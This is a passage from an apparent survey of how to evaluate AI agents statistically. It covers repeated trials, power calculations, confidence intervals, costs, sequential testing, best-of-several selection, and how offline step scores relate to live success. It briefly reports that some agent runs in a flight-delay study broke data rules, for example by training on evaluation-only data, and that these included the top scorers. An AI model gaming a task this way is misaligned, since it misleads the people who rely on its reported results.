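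Repeated trials of one task also form a group. Their intraclass correlation is b/(b + w), and the same design effect formula applies with m trials in place of g tasks. This correlation is about 0.67 for the small coding agent above, so four trials per task have a design effect of about 3. The 512 trials therefore estimate performance on new tasks about as precisely as 171 tasks tried once.

According to Bjarnason and colleagues, *Stochasticity in agentic evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposed this correlation as a measure of how stable an agent's results are, and found that it varies with task complexity and model ability. A high value means that the outcome depends more on which task the agent gets than on luck.

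The measure is hard to compare between benchmarks because it also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the invented table from the first section, it is 0.41 across all five tasks. If we remove the task the agent always solves and the one it never solves, the estimate drops to zero, although the agent is the same. An evaluator who wants to know how erratic an agent is should also report the within-task variance.

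### Published counts and their units

Three of the studies described earlier calculated how many repeats a comparison needs. The counts in the table are per arm, for 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Study | Difference to detect | What one repeat is | Repeats per arm | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 2 points on SWE-bench Verified | a benchmark run of 500 trials | 9 | 1.3 |
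| Bjarnason and colleagues | 1 point on SWE-bench Verified | a benchmark run of 500 trials | 36 | 0.7 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 0.0091 AUC, from a larger model | one trial on one task | 21 | 0.9 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 0.0067 or 0.0039 AUC, between harnesses | one trial on one task | 39 or 113 | 0.6 or 0.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 3.4 points, on four benchmarks | producing a new artifact and testing it once | 5 to 23 | 2.0 to 0.8 |
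| Zeng and colleagues | 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench | producing a new artifact and testing it once | 181 | 0.3 |

The counts all follow from the same formula, and most of the differences between them come from the last column. Detecting a difference of about one standard deviation takes about 16 repeats, regardless of what counts as a repeat.

The number of trials in a repeat varies widely. Nine benchmark runs on SWE-bench Verified are 4,500 trials per arm, while 21 repeats of the flight-delay task are 21 trials. The score from a benchmark run has a small standard deviation because it averages over 500 tasks. With half as many tasks of the same kind, the variance would double, so the comparison would need twice as many runs but the same total number of trials.

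In the study by Zeng and colleagues, testing each artifact (a rewritten prompt, for example) many times would reduce the number of repeats needed to detect a 3.4-point difference. That number would fall from 23 to about 3 on Terminal-Bench, but only from 19 to about 9 on ALFWorld, where artifact quality varies more.

The counts also apply to different questions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a study of one task can't show how agents compare across many tasks, or vice versa. The 36 benchmark runs would establish a 1-point difference on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but might not establish it for other, similar tasks. If the true difference between the agents varies from task to task as much as in Miller's corrected example, even unlimited runs of the 500 tasks can't reliably reveal a difference of less than 3.6 points on tasks of this kind.

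Some entries in such tables are also too optimistic because they hold only if the experimenter already knows the standard deviation. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues list one run per arm as enough to detect a 10-point difference at the usual standard, but one run per arm provides no estimate of the standard deviation.

### When normal approximations fail

The formulas so far assume that averages follow a normal distribution, which is usually reasonable for scores on hundreds of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this on their twelve sets of ten benchmark scores. Eleven sets passed, but a test on ten values would miss moderate departures from normality.

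With few trials, the normal approximation can fail badly. Its 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of trials. If an agent passes all ten trials of a task, the interval is 100% ± 0, even though ten passes can't rule out that the agent sometimes fails. If the agent passes nine, the interval runs from 71% to an impossible 109%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often different intervals contained the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal approximation, contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which repeatedly resample the observed results, were also unreliable in small samples.

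Two alternatives worked well. The Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. It never extends below 0% or above 100%. For nine passes in ten trials it runs from 60% to 98%, and for ten passes from 72% to 100%. The other alternative is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. For ten passes in ten trials, it runs from 72% to 99.8%.

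Fisher's exact test compares two agents by calculating how often chance would divide their combined successes at least as unevenly as in the experiment. With five trials per agent, a result of five passes against two is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.17), while five against one is barely significant (p = 0.048).

The earlier figure of 17 trials per arm for telling 50% from 90% is also too low for Fisher's test. The exact power with 17 trials is about 63% rather than 80%, and a standard correction for small counts raises the requirement to about 22 per arm. Fisher's test is cautious, however. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend Bayesian intervals for the difference, which had close to the intended accuracy at every sample size they tried. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired version when both agents have attempted the same questions.

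### When no trial has failed

For work such as sending payments, the important quantity may be the rate of a rare and serious failure. Suppose that an agent completes n independent trials without one. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

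After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Twenty failure-free trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14% (15% by the approximation). Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 failure-free trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000. A single failure raises the bound.

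This bound also depends on whether we want the failure rate on the tasks tested or on new tasks of the same kind. Suppose an agent attempts 30 tasks ten times each and never fails. The 300 trials show that its average failure rate on those 30 tasks is below about 1%. But if the agent always failed on one in ten of the tasks it will meet in use, there would still be about a 4% chance that a random sample of 30 contained none of those tasks. The bound for new tasks is therefore closer to 3/30, or 10%.

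A bound on the failure rate from short trials is also a weak guarantee for long ones. One hundred trials of 50 steps without a failure give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate per trial. If the chance of failure at each step stayed constant, a rate of 3% over 50 steps would become 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, over 500 steps. This extrapolation would be too low if the chance of failure at each step rises as the agent works.

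## What do trials cost, and what can a small budget establish?

Detecting a 1-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes 36 benchmark runs per arm. With 500 tasks and two arms, that is 36,000 trials, which would cost $36,000 at $1 per trial. Teams that test agents on long tasks can often afford only a few dozen trials.

### Tokens, environment, time and grading

The largest expense is usually the model's tokens. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial. At that price, 36,000 trials would cost about $66,000. One benchmark run cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

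A higher price did not guarantee a better result. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one harness solved 42.3% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another solved 40.0% for $1,577. Each agent had only one run, so the seven-task difference could be luck. The costs are also uncertain, because the leaderboard's page for *Online Mind2Web* leaves out caching discounts and, according to a notice from October 2026, lists some costs at exactly double the true figure. The price ratio between these two agents could therefore be as low as about 5 or as high as about 18, even before accounting for discounts.

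*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected costs from the same leaderboard. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, agents cost between $0.08 and $32.00 per task, with a median of $3.26. The 36,000 trials would cost about $2,900 with the cheapest agent and $1.15 million with the most expensive.

Long tasks can cost far more. On the AI research tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks, with a limit of three hours per task. The median successful trial took 57 minutes, and the median number of steps to a solution was 58 for one model and 218 for another. Only 189 of 1,143 trials succeeded, so most of the money probably went on failed trials.

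Running the environment can cost as much as running the model. One full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), another set of AI research tasks, costs over $300 in model fees and about $360 in processor time. Each 12-hour scientific trial by Zhong and colleagues used eight high-end processors, which adds $288 per trial at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

Elapsed time depends on how many trials a team can run at once. Running 40 three-hour trials takes five days in sequence, or three hours in parallel. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, agents spent 48% to 76% of each trial waiting for the model. A shorter time limit would save money, but 42% of the successes came after the first hour. With a one-hour limit, the model Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, mainly because its steps were slow.

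Grading costs much more when experts have to read the result than when a program can check it. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on experts to grade agents that look for security flaws. Security researchers first listed 108 known flaws in three applications. A language model then matches each agent's findings to the list, and experts regularly review the unmatched ones, because some may be real flaws that the list lacks.

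### How caching changed the price of one job

Token costs rise faster than the number of steps because the harness usually sends the whole history to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 210,000 tokens in total over 20 steps and 20.1 million over 200 steps, almost 100 times as many.

Prompt caching makes this cheaper. The company that hosts the model stores its processing of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the list-price cost of their flight-delay job in six harnesses, all running DeepSeek V4 Flash. A run cost $0.08 in PI and $1.86 in Claude Code. The host served 97% to 98% of PI's input from the cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's.

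If Claude Code had got the same share of its input from the cache as PI did, it would have cost about $0.20. Caching therefore accounts for a factor of about nine in the cost difference, and Claude Code's greater use of tokens accounts for the rest. The caching problem was specific to this combination of harness and model. With the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same host, Claude Code got 96% to 97% of its input from the cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not establish what caused the problem.

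These averages come from only three runs per harness, but that is enough to show that Claude Code costs more than PI here. Claude Code's cheapest run cost $1.21, and PI's most expensive cost $0.11. A team with a small budget can detect differences this large but is unlikely to detect much smaller ones.

### Fewer tasks, shorter trials and unequal arms

Comparing two agents on the same tasks saves trials if they find similar tasks hard. A team can save more by leaving out tasks that both agents would always pass or both would always fail, because these add nothing to the measured difference. The small coding agent described earlier had mixed results on only 35 of 128 tasks. If a modified version had the same results as the original on the other 93, testing both versions on the 35 would measure the difference just as well with 73% fewer trials. A 10-point gain on the 35 tasks would then be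 a 2.7-point gain on all 128.

This assumes that the team can predict which tasks will be uninformative. If the new version could solve some tasks that the old one always failed, dropping those tasks would hide its most important improvement. The team must also choose the tasks using earlier results, not the trials it is about to analyze.

Ndzomga tested a rule that keeps only tasks that were solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A pass or fail gives the most information about an agent's ability when its chance of success is near 50%. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The hardest test used agents whose harness had not been used to choose the tasks. Even then, the best selection method put about 90% of pairs of agents in the same order as the full benchmark did. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate. The rule needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and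 one benchmark, SciCode, had only four.

The 90% figure is less reassuring for an A/B comparison, because the pairs in the wrong order are probably those with similar scores, which are the hardest to compare. The agreement is also somewhat too high, because the smaller set's score came from the same trials as part of the full score, so good luck raised both. Conde and colleagues choose tasks, within a cost limit, by how well the tasks' scores matched full results in the past. They recommend rechecking the choice as agents change.

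*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens the trials instead. A classifier predicts from the trajectory so far whether a trial will succeed, and the trial stops once the prediction is certain enough. This saved many steps while largely preserving success rates and rankings. The method relies on new agents succeeding and failing in recognizable ways, so an agent that often recovers late could get too low a score.

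When one arm of a comparison is much cheaper, it should get more trials. In the flight-delay study, a run cost about $9.47 with the larger model and $0.62 with the smaller one. The 21 runs per arm needed to detect the larger model's advantage would cost about $212 in total. If the two models' results vary equally, 13 runs of the larger model and 55 of the smaller one would give the same precision for about $157.

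### Stopping a comparison early

Experimenters often run a few trials, look at the result, and run more if it is unclear. With an ordinary significance test, this produces too many false alarms. The threshold of 1.96 standard errors limits false alarms to 5% only if the experimenter looks once, after a number of trials chosen in advance. Even if the arms are equally good, the measured difference fluctuates as results come in, and each look is another chance to find it beyond the threshold.

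| Equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

One remedy is to decide in advance when to look at the results and to use a stricter threshold. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends a version of Pocock's method, which in its classic form applies the same threshold at every look. With five looks, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The experiment needs about 23% more trials if it runs to the end, but it can stop much sooner if the difference is large.

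An anytime-valid test lets the experimenter check the results after every trial and stop at any point. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes one for agents that revise their own prompts. The current and proposed versions attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for each counted task, bets half of the stake on the proposed version. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the proposed version solved the task and by 0.5 if the current version did. The proposed version replaces the current one if the stake reaches 20.

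If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, so the average stake never rises above 1. The stake can therefore reach 20 in at most one of every 20 such tests, because a higher rate would push the average above 1. This limit holds no matter how often the experimenter checks the results.

The freedom to stop at any time makes real improvements harder to detect. The new version needs eight straight wins to reach 20, because seven give 1.5⁷, or 17.1. An ordinary one-sided test planned for five counted tasks would accept five straight wins. Betting half the stake also works badly for small improvements. If a version wins six of every ten counted tasks, a stake of 1 becomes 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or 0.71, after ten tasks, so the test would usually reject the version even with unlimited tasks. Betting a fifth of the stake would turn 1 into 1.22, but reaching 20 would typically take about 150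 counted tasks.

ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that answered school mathematics and science questions. When no real improvement was available on the mathematics questions, a simple rule that kept any change with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On fresh questions, 72% to 100% of these changes did not help. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. When the experiment included one large improvement, PACE found it with about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions was just as accurate, so the accuracy came from proper testing rather than early stopping.

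These results come from single answers, so applying them to long trials is an extrapolation. The guarantee also covers each proposal separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless proposals could still accept five on average. The test assumes that when the new version is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss, whatever the earlier results were. This can fail if many related tasks come in a row. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) uses a similar approach to find the best few of many models with fewer questions. It assumes that the questions are drawn independently from a source that does not change.

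Long trials add another problem because some agents take longer to succeed than others. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median successful trial took 24 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 141 minutes for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An experimenter who checked the results after an hour would see most of GPT's successes and few of DeepSeek's. Sequential tests should therefore use completed pairs of trials, in an order fixed in advance. These tests save nothing if the team has already started all the trials in parallel. A comparison that stops early also tends to overstate the difference, because it is more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated it.

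### Getting one good result

A team may need only one good program, not a ranking of agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what happens if a team runs an agent several times, rejects any result that breaks the rules, and keeps the remaining program with the best score on data the agent was allowed to use. The table shows the chosen program's AUC on flights the agent never saw.

| Attempts | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
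|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Three attempts raised the median by 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), but three runs per agent were far too few to rank the agents. The extra attempts mainly protected against a bad result. At this study's token prices, three attempts cost about $2 and ten cost about $8, not counting the work of checking them.

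Choosing a program is easier than ranking agents because a test measures each finished program precisely, while an agent's programs vary widely from run to run. Keeping the best of several attempts therefore requires an accurate and affordable way to compare finished results. Without one, a team may pick an attempt that scored highest by chance.

The check for rule-breaking has to come first. Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. The seven highest-scoring runs were among them, so a team that looked only at scores would have been especially likely to choose a run that broke the rules.

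The benefit also shrank on flights from the following year, where the best of three attempts was only 0.0022 better than a single attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka devised the policy after scoring the runs, so a new experiment would provide stronger evidence.

For some tasks, the results of several attempts can be combined. Conde and colleagues merged the security flaws that each agent found in three runs. With Claude Sonnet, the merged results from the harness Strix included almost twice as many of the known flaws as a single run, with few additional false reports. PentAGI, using the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its merged results scored lower than an average run on a metric that penalizes false reports heavily.

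### Should the best run count?

Zhong and colleagues argue that the best run matters most on discovery tasks, because one new scientific idea is valuable even if the agent finds it only occasionally. They therefore use their tasks to look for discoveries rather than to rank agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka and Bjarnason and colleagues both emphasize that evaluators need repeated runs to know what an agent usually does.

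The two views answer different questions, but both require repeated runs. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on a task that involves predicting power flow through an electrical grid. The agent improved on the published result by 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. In the two better runs, it found a new way to set up the training. Someone who saw only one run could have concluded either that the agent makes this discovery or that it does not. Even with four runs, the 95% interval for its chance of making the discovery is about 15% to 85%.

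A best-run score is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because more attempts tend to raise the best score. In *Beyond Final Scores*, the best of three attempts averaged 0.790 for Claude Opus 4.7 at $89.90 per task and 0.772 for GPT-5.5 at $16.50. For the same money, a user could run GPT-5.5 about five times as often, which might give it the higher best score. The number of attempts should include failed ones. Zhong and colleagues repeated any run that left no usable model to score, and Gemini produced a usable model on the first attempt for only 13 of 20 benchmarks.

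### A plan for 40 long trials

Suppose a team wants to know whether to replace agent A with agent B for its software work, and can afford 40 trials of up to three hours each. At an assumed $50 per trial, model usage would cost $2,000. Since the agents will face new tasks, the team should choose 20 different tasks and run each agent once on every task.

A team comparing agents A and B on a small budget should take tasks from as many projects as possible and leave out those that earlier results suggest both agents will pass or both will fail. Before starting, it should write down the agents' versions, the time limit, the grading method, how it will treat crashed trials, and the smallest difference that would justify switching. It can run two tasks first to check the harness, grader and costs, and discard those results if anything needs fixing. It should then run A and B on each task at about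 the same time, so that changes in the hosted service affect both.

The analysis compares the number of tasks that only B solved with the number that only A solved. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level favors B if these counts are at least 6 to 0, 8 to 1 or 10 to 2. If A's success rate is 50% and B's is 90%, the experiment has about a 69% chance of showing that B is better. If B's is 70%, the chance is only about 15%. Both figures assume that these success rates don't vary from task to task.

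A planned look after ten tasks would rarely help. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with two looks, the team would need a result of at least 7 to 0 at the halfway point. Even if the true rates were 50% and 90%, this would happen only about 8% of the time. Checking early for crashes, rule violations and unexpected costs is still worthwhile, because a problem like the caching failure would show up within a few trials.

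Suppose B alone solves six tasks, A alone solves two, and they have the same result on the other 12. B is ahead by 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −6 to 46. The team should not claim that B is better or that the agents are equally good. It could still choose B if B is cheaper or switching is easy, as long as it gives that as the reason.

Conde and colleagues recommend that small studies report Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, alongside a significance test. Cohen's d describes the size of the measured difference but does not make it more certain. With three runs per arm, d has a standard error of about 0.8 even when the true difference is zero, so the team should also report an interval.

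Even a clear win for B would leave some claims unsupported. The tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so B's score is not its success rate on ordinary work. If B has both a new model and a new harness, the result does not show which one helped. A few wins on one type of task do not establish that B is strong at that type. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would not show that B rarely fails.

The plan would differ for other goals. If the team has one recurring job with a continuous score, it can run each agent 20 times on that job and detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations with 80% power. If it only needs good results, it can use one agent for 13 jobs, make three attempts at each, and keep the best result that passes its checks. That would use 39 trials but not show whether another agent could have done better.

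## Does step accuracy predict whether the task gets done?

Step scores can replace full trials only if agents with better step scores also complete more tasks. On phone and web tasks they tend to, but the relationship is loose. When two agents choose the recorded action equally often, one can still complete twice as many tasks as the other.

### How offline scoring works

Offline evaluation uses a recording of a person doing a task. Each step pairs a screen with the action the person took there. The evaluator shows the model the goal, the screen and the person's earlier actions, and asks for the next action. A program compares the answer with the recorded action. The evaluator then moves on to the next recorded screen, even if the model's action would have led to a different screen.

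*Mind2Web* used this method in 2023, and researchers still use it. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), a click counts as correct if it lands on the right element, a text entry if the text matches, and a scroll if it goes in the right direction. Besides the step success rate, some studies report an offline task success rate, the share of recordings in which the model matched every action.

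Suppose a hypothetical agent has to switch off notifications from a news app, and the recording of the task has six steps. The agent tends to use shortcuts and search boxes.

| Recorded screen | Recorded action | Agent's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | Open Settings | Press and hold the news app's icon | no |
| Settings | Tap "Notifications" | Type "news" in the search box | no |
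| Notifications | Scroll down | Tap the search icon | no |
| List showing the news app | Tap the news app | Tap the news app | yes |
| The news app's notifications | Switch them off | Switch them off | yes |
| Same screen, switched off | Finish | Finish | yes |

The agent's step success rate is 50%, and it fails the task offline. But all three rejected answers are sensible. On a real phone, the agent would hold the icon, open the app's information page, tap "Notifications", switch notifications off and finish. It would complete the task in five actions, one fewer than the person.

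An agent can also have high step accuracy and still fail the task. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a live trial in which an agent had to open a file in a browser, press a button five times, remember the numbers that appeared, and enter their product. The agent remembered the numbers, but at step 11 it calculated 9 × 10 × 9 × 5 × 5 as 2,250 instead of 20,250. If a recording of this task had 12 steps and the agent matched the other 11, its step accuracy would be 92% even though it failed the task.

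### How closely step scores track live success

In online evaluation, the agent's actions take effect. AndroidWorld, for example, has 116 tasks in working Android apps, and a program checks the state of the apps after the agent finishes. Lu and colleagues compared models' success on AndroidWorld with their offline step scores on two sets of recordings, AndroidControl-High and GUI Odyssey.

They also proposed a metric called Semi-Online Performance (SOP). It uses recordings too, but the model's input includes its own earlier reasoning and actions instead of the person's, and the test ends at the first mismatch. The SOP score is the average of two numbers, the mean share of each recording that the model completed and the share of recordings it completed in full.

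Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, using step scores averaged over five benchmarks. In their semi-online version, the history contains the model's own action and reasoning at each step where its action matched the recording. After a mismatch, the test continues with the person's action in the history instead.

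Both studies report R², the share of the variation in AndroidWorld success that a fitted line accounts for. If the line is straight, the square root of R² is the size of the correlation.

| Study | Score compared with AndroidWorld | R² | Correlation | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | AndroidControl-High, offline | 0.470 | 0.69 | not stated, 9 in the tables |
| Lu and colleagues | GUI Odyssey, offline | 0.398 | 0.63 | not stated, 9 in the tables |
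| Lu and colleagues | SOP | 0.934 | 0.97 | not stated, 11 in the tables |
| Qu and colleagues | Five benchmarks, offline | 0.48 | 0.69 | 6 |
| Qu and colleagues | Five benchmarks, semi-online | 0.62 | 0.79 | 6 |

(The counts for Lu and colleagues are open-model entries that have both scores. One model appears twice among the 11, with different prompts.)

A correlation of 0.69 is useful but leaves about half the variation in live success unexplained. The nine entries for AndroidControl-High give an R² of about 0.50, close to the published figure. Predicting their live success from the step score typically misses by about 6 percentage points, while the actual success rates range only from 12% to 34%. AgentCPM-GUI matched 69.2% of steps and completed 16.4% of the live tasks, while UI-S1-7B matched 68.2% and completed 34.0%.

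Step scores can also mislead a developer who is comparing versions of one model. Lu and colleagues trained the same base model in several ways. Rewarding it for matching recorded actions, given the recorded history, raised its step score from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success rate rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%, which is one extra task. Ordinary training on examples gave a lower step score, 56.1%, but a live success rate of 21.7%. The seven-task difference between the two trained versions could be luck, but a developer choosing by step score would have picked the one that completed fewer tasks.

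### Is a semi-online score better?

The R² of 0.934 for SOP is weak evidence that it solves the problem. Lu and colleagues validated a metric they had proposed, and they trained their best model in a way that closely resembles the test. Five of the nine entries with all the scores are one base model and versions of it that they trained. The published figure also seems to depend on which models they included. The 11 entries in their results give an R² of about 0.57 for SOP. On the nine that also have an AndroidControl-High score, SOP reaches about 0.71, against 0.50 for the offline score. SOP still does better, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

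Models with similar SOP scores can differ widely in how many tasks they complete. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had an SOP score of 13.0 and the 32-billion-parameter version had 14.0, but on AndroidWorld the smaller one completed 14.9% of the tasks and the larger one 28.3%.

SOP also differs from an ordinary step score in keeping the model's own history and in stopping at the first mismatch. Either difference could explain a higher correlation. Qu and colleagues changed only the history between their two step scores, so their experiment tests the effect of history more cleanly.

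Qu and colleagues tested too few models, only six, to establish whether the semi-online score predicts task success better than the offline score. If the models were a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation with task success would run from about −0.3 to 0.96 for the offline score and from about −0.1 to 0.98 for the semi-online score. The semi-online score's apparent advantage also depends on the weakest model. Without that model, the R² is 0.67 for the offline score and 0.65 for the semi-online score. Qu and colleagues also report two semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.66 and 54.84. They used the higher one to calculate the semi-online R² of 0.62, and the lower one would reduce it to 0.54.

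A theorem in *GUI-Libra* (2026) helps explain why step scores don't reliably predict live success. It assumes that an agent fails a task only if it takes at least one invalid action, so an agent that rarely takes invalid actions must usually succeed. This reasoning applies to the screens the agent reaches and counts every valid action as correct. Offline scores are instead computed on screens a person reached, and usually only one action per screen counts as correct.

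### More than one right way

*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of accepting only one action at each step. It keeps a single recorded path for each task but lists all the valid actions at each step. Language models suggested candidates, annotators added and removed some, and three people checked each step. The full set has 508 tasks with an average of 8.2 steps, and an average step has 2.95 valid actions. An agent that chose among the valid actions at random would never make a mistake, but it would match the recorded action only about a third of the time.

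Im and colleagues then scored one agent, m3a running GPT-4.1, in four ways on the same 105 AndroidWorld tasks. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Success on all 105 tasks | Success on the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, one valid action per step | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Offline, several valid actions per step | 34.0% | 47.9% |
| Live, checked by a program | 30.6% | 14.6% |
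| Live, judged by people | 32.3% | 17.4% |

The offline test understated the agent's success by 16 points, or half, when it accepted only one action per step as valid. Accepting several actions per step brought the total within 2 points of the human judgment.

Im and colleagues describe this match as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but that figure compares only the two totals, not results on individual tasks. The multi-action score was about 30 points too high on the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens and about 3.5 points too low on the other 89, so the errors partly cancel out in the total.

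Im and colleagues attribute the high score on crowded screens to how the test proceeds after each action. Annotators tend to record the shortest route. If an agent chooses a valid but longer one, the test accepts the action and returns the agent to the short route, so the agent never has to complete the harder route it chose.

*ElderBench* (2026), a set of phone tasks for older users, avoids this by merging several recordings of each task into a graph. An agent can follow any recorded branch, and succeeds if it reaches the end and declares the task finished. This method requires much more recording. For the AndroidWorld tasks, Im and colleagues estimate that annotators would have to visit about 6,500 pages to cover every valid path, compared with 991 for a single path.

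Two web agents show the same problem in live trials, where their own actions determined what they saw. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) ran both on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, but one chose each action after seeing the current page, while the other wrote a full plan before it started. Shahnovsky and Dror completed 794 of the tasks themselves, and a model judge counted how many of the human steps each agent matched at some point in its trajectory.

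| | Step-by-step agent | Plan-ahead agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 38.4% | 36.3% |
| Human steps matched, all tasks | 82% | 58% |
| Human steps matched, successful tasks | 89% | 63% |
| Average length of trajectory | 15 steps | 20 steps |

The step-by-step agent matched far more of the human steps, but its 2-point lead in task success could easily be due to chance. Even when the plan-ahead agent succeeded, it skipped or replaced more than a third of the human steps. The averages imply that the step-by-step agent matched about 78% or more of the human steps in the tasks it failed, so an evaluator who saw only the step scores would rate its typical failure above the plan-ahead agent's typical success. Within each agent, though, successful trials had higher step scores than failed ones.

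The task success rates are doubtful. For individual websites, Shahnovsky and Dror list rates between 4.0% and 12.3% for the step-by-step agent and between 2.5% and 13.0% for the plan-ahead agent. Their overall rates are higher than the rate on any single site, which is impossible for an average. Either the site figures are shares of all tasks, or the site rates were added when they should have been averaged. If they were wrongly added, neither agent completed more than 13% of the tasks. Either way, the two agents have similar task success rates.

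One of their examples shows how hard it is to use a single human path as the standard. The task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. After looking up the walk, the person pressed a button that reversed the route, making Harvard the starting point. The plan-ahead agent planned to type "Harvard University" as the new starting point, which works just as well but doesn't match the person's action. The agent's plan also left out choosing walking directions, which is a real mistake. But the human record is missing a step too, because the person chose walking directions for the first part and never switched to driving for the second.

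### Borrowed history

An offline test gives the agent a history in which every earlier action was right. In live use, the agent has to continue from its own actions, including its mistakes. A step error rate from an offline test therefore applies only until the agent first leaves the recorded path.

Research on imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability e at each step of a T-step task, and is completely lost after its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it costs that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected number of lost steps is

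Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1 to T

This sum is at most eT² or T, whichever is smaller. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain why the loss is at most on the order of that value, a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010.

| Steps in task (T) | Offline step score | Expected errors offline | Expected steps lost in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
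| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 114 |

The offline score is the same in both rows, but a task ten times as long loses almost 60 times as many steps. This is the worst case, and an agent that recovers from its mistakes loses far fewer steps. The bound applies to lost steps rather than failed tasks. The chance of making any mistake is at most eT, so the chance of failure does not grow with the square of the task's length. The bound still shows why an error rate measured on recorded screens gives little information about what happens after a mistake.

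The same gap appears in driving research. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) report in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical offline prediction error can drive very differently.

Qu and colleagues measured part of the effect for phone agents. When they put a model's own correct actions and reasoning into the history, step accuracy rose by 0.05 to 3.7 points for eight models and fell by 0.75 points for a ninth. Testing models on a history that isn't their own therefore puts some at a greater disadvantage than others and can change their ranking. In a further experiment with GUI-Owl-7B, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers replaced more of the recorded history with the model's own correct steps.

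These effects are small, but neither semi-online test shows the model its own mistakes. SOP stops at the first mismatch, and Qu and colleagues replace each mismatched action with the person's. The tests therefore omit the case where the imitation-learning bound predicts the most damage and where self-conditioning could make further errors more likely.

### Some steps matter more than others

A step success rate gives every step the same weight, although one wrong step can make the whole task fail. Im and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested four small open models on their 508 tasks. These results are all offline, and each step has several valid actions.

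| Model | Actions correct | Tasks completed | Tasks completed if opening the app and finishing don't count |
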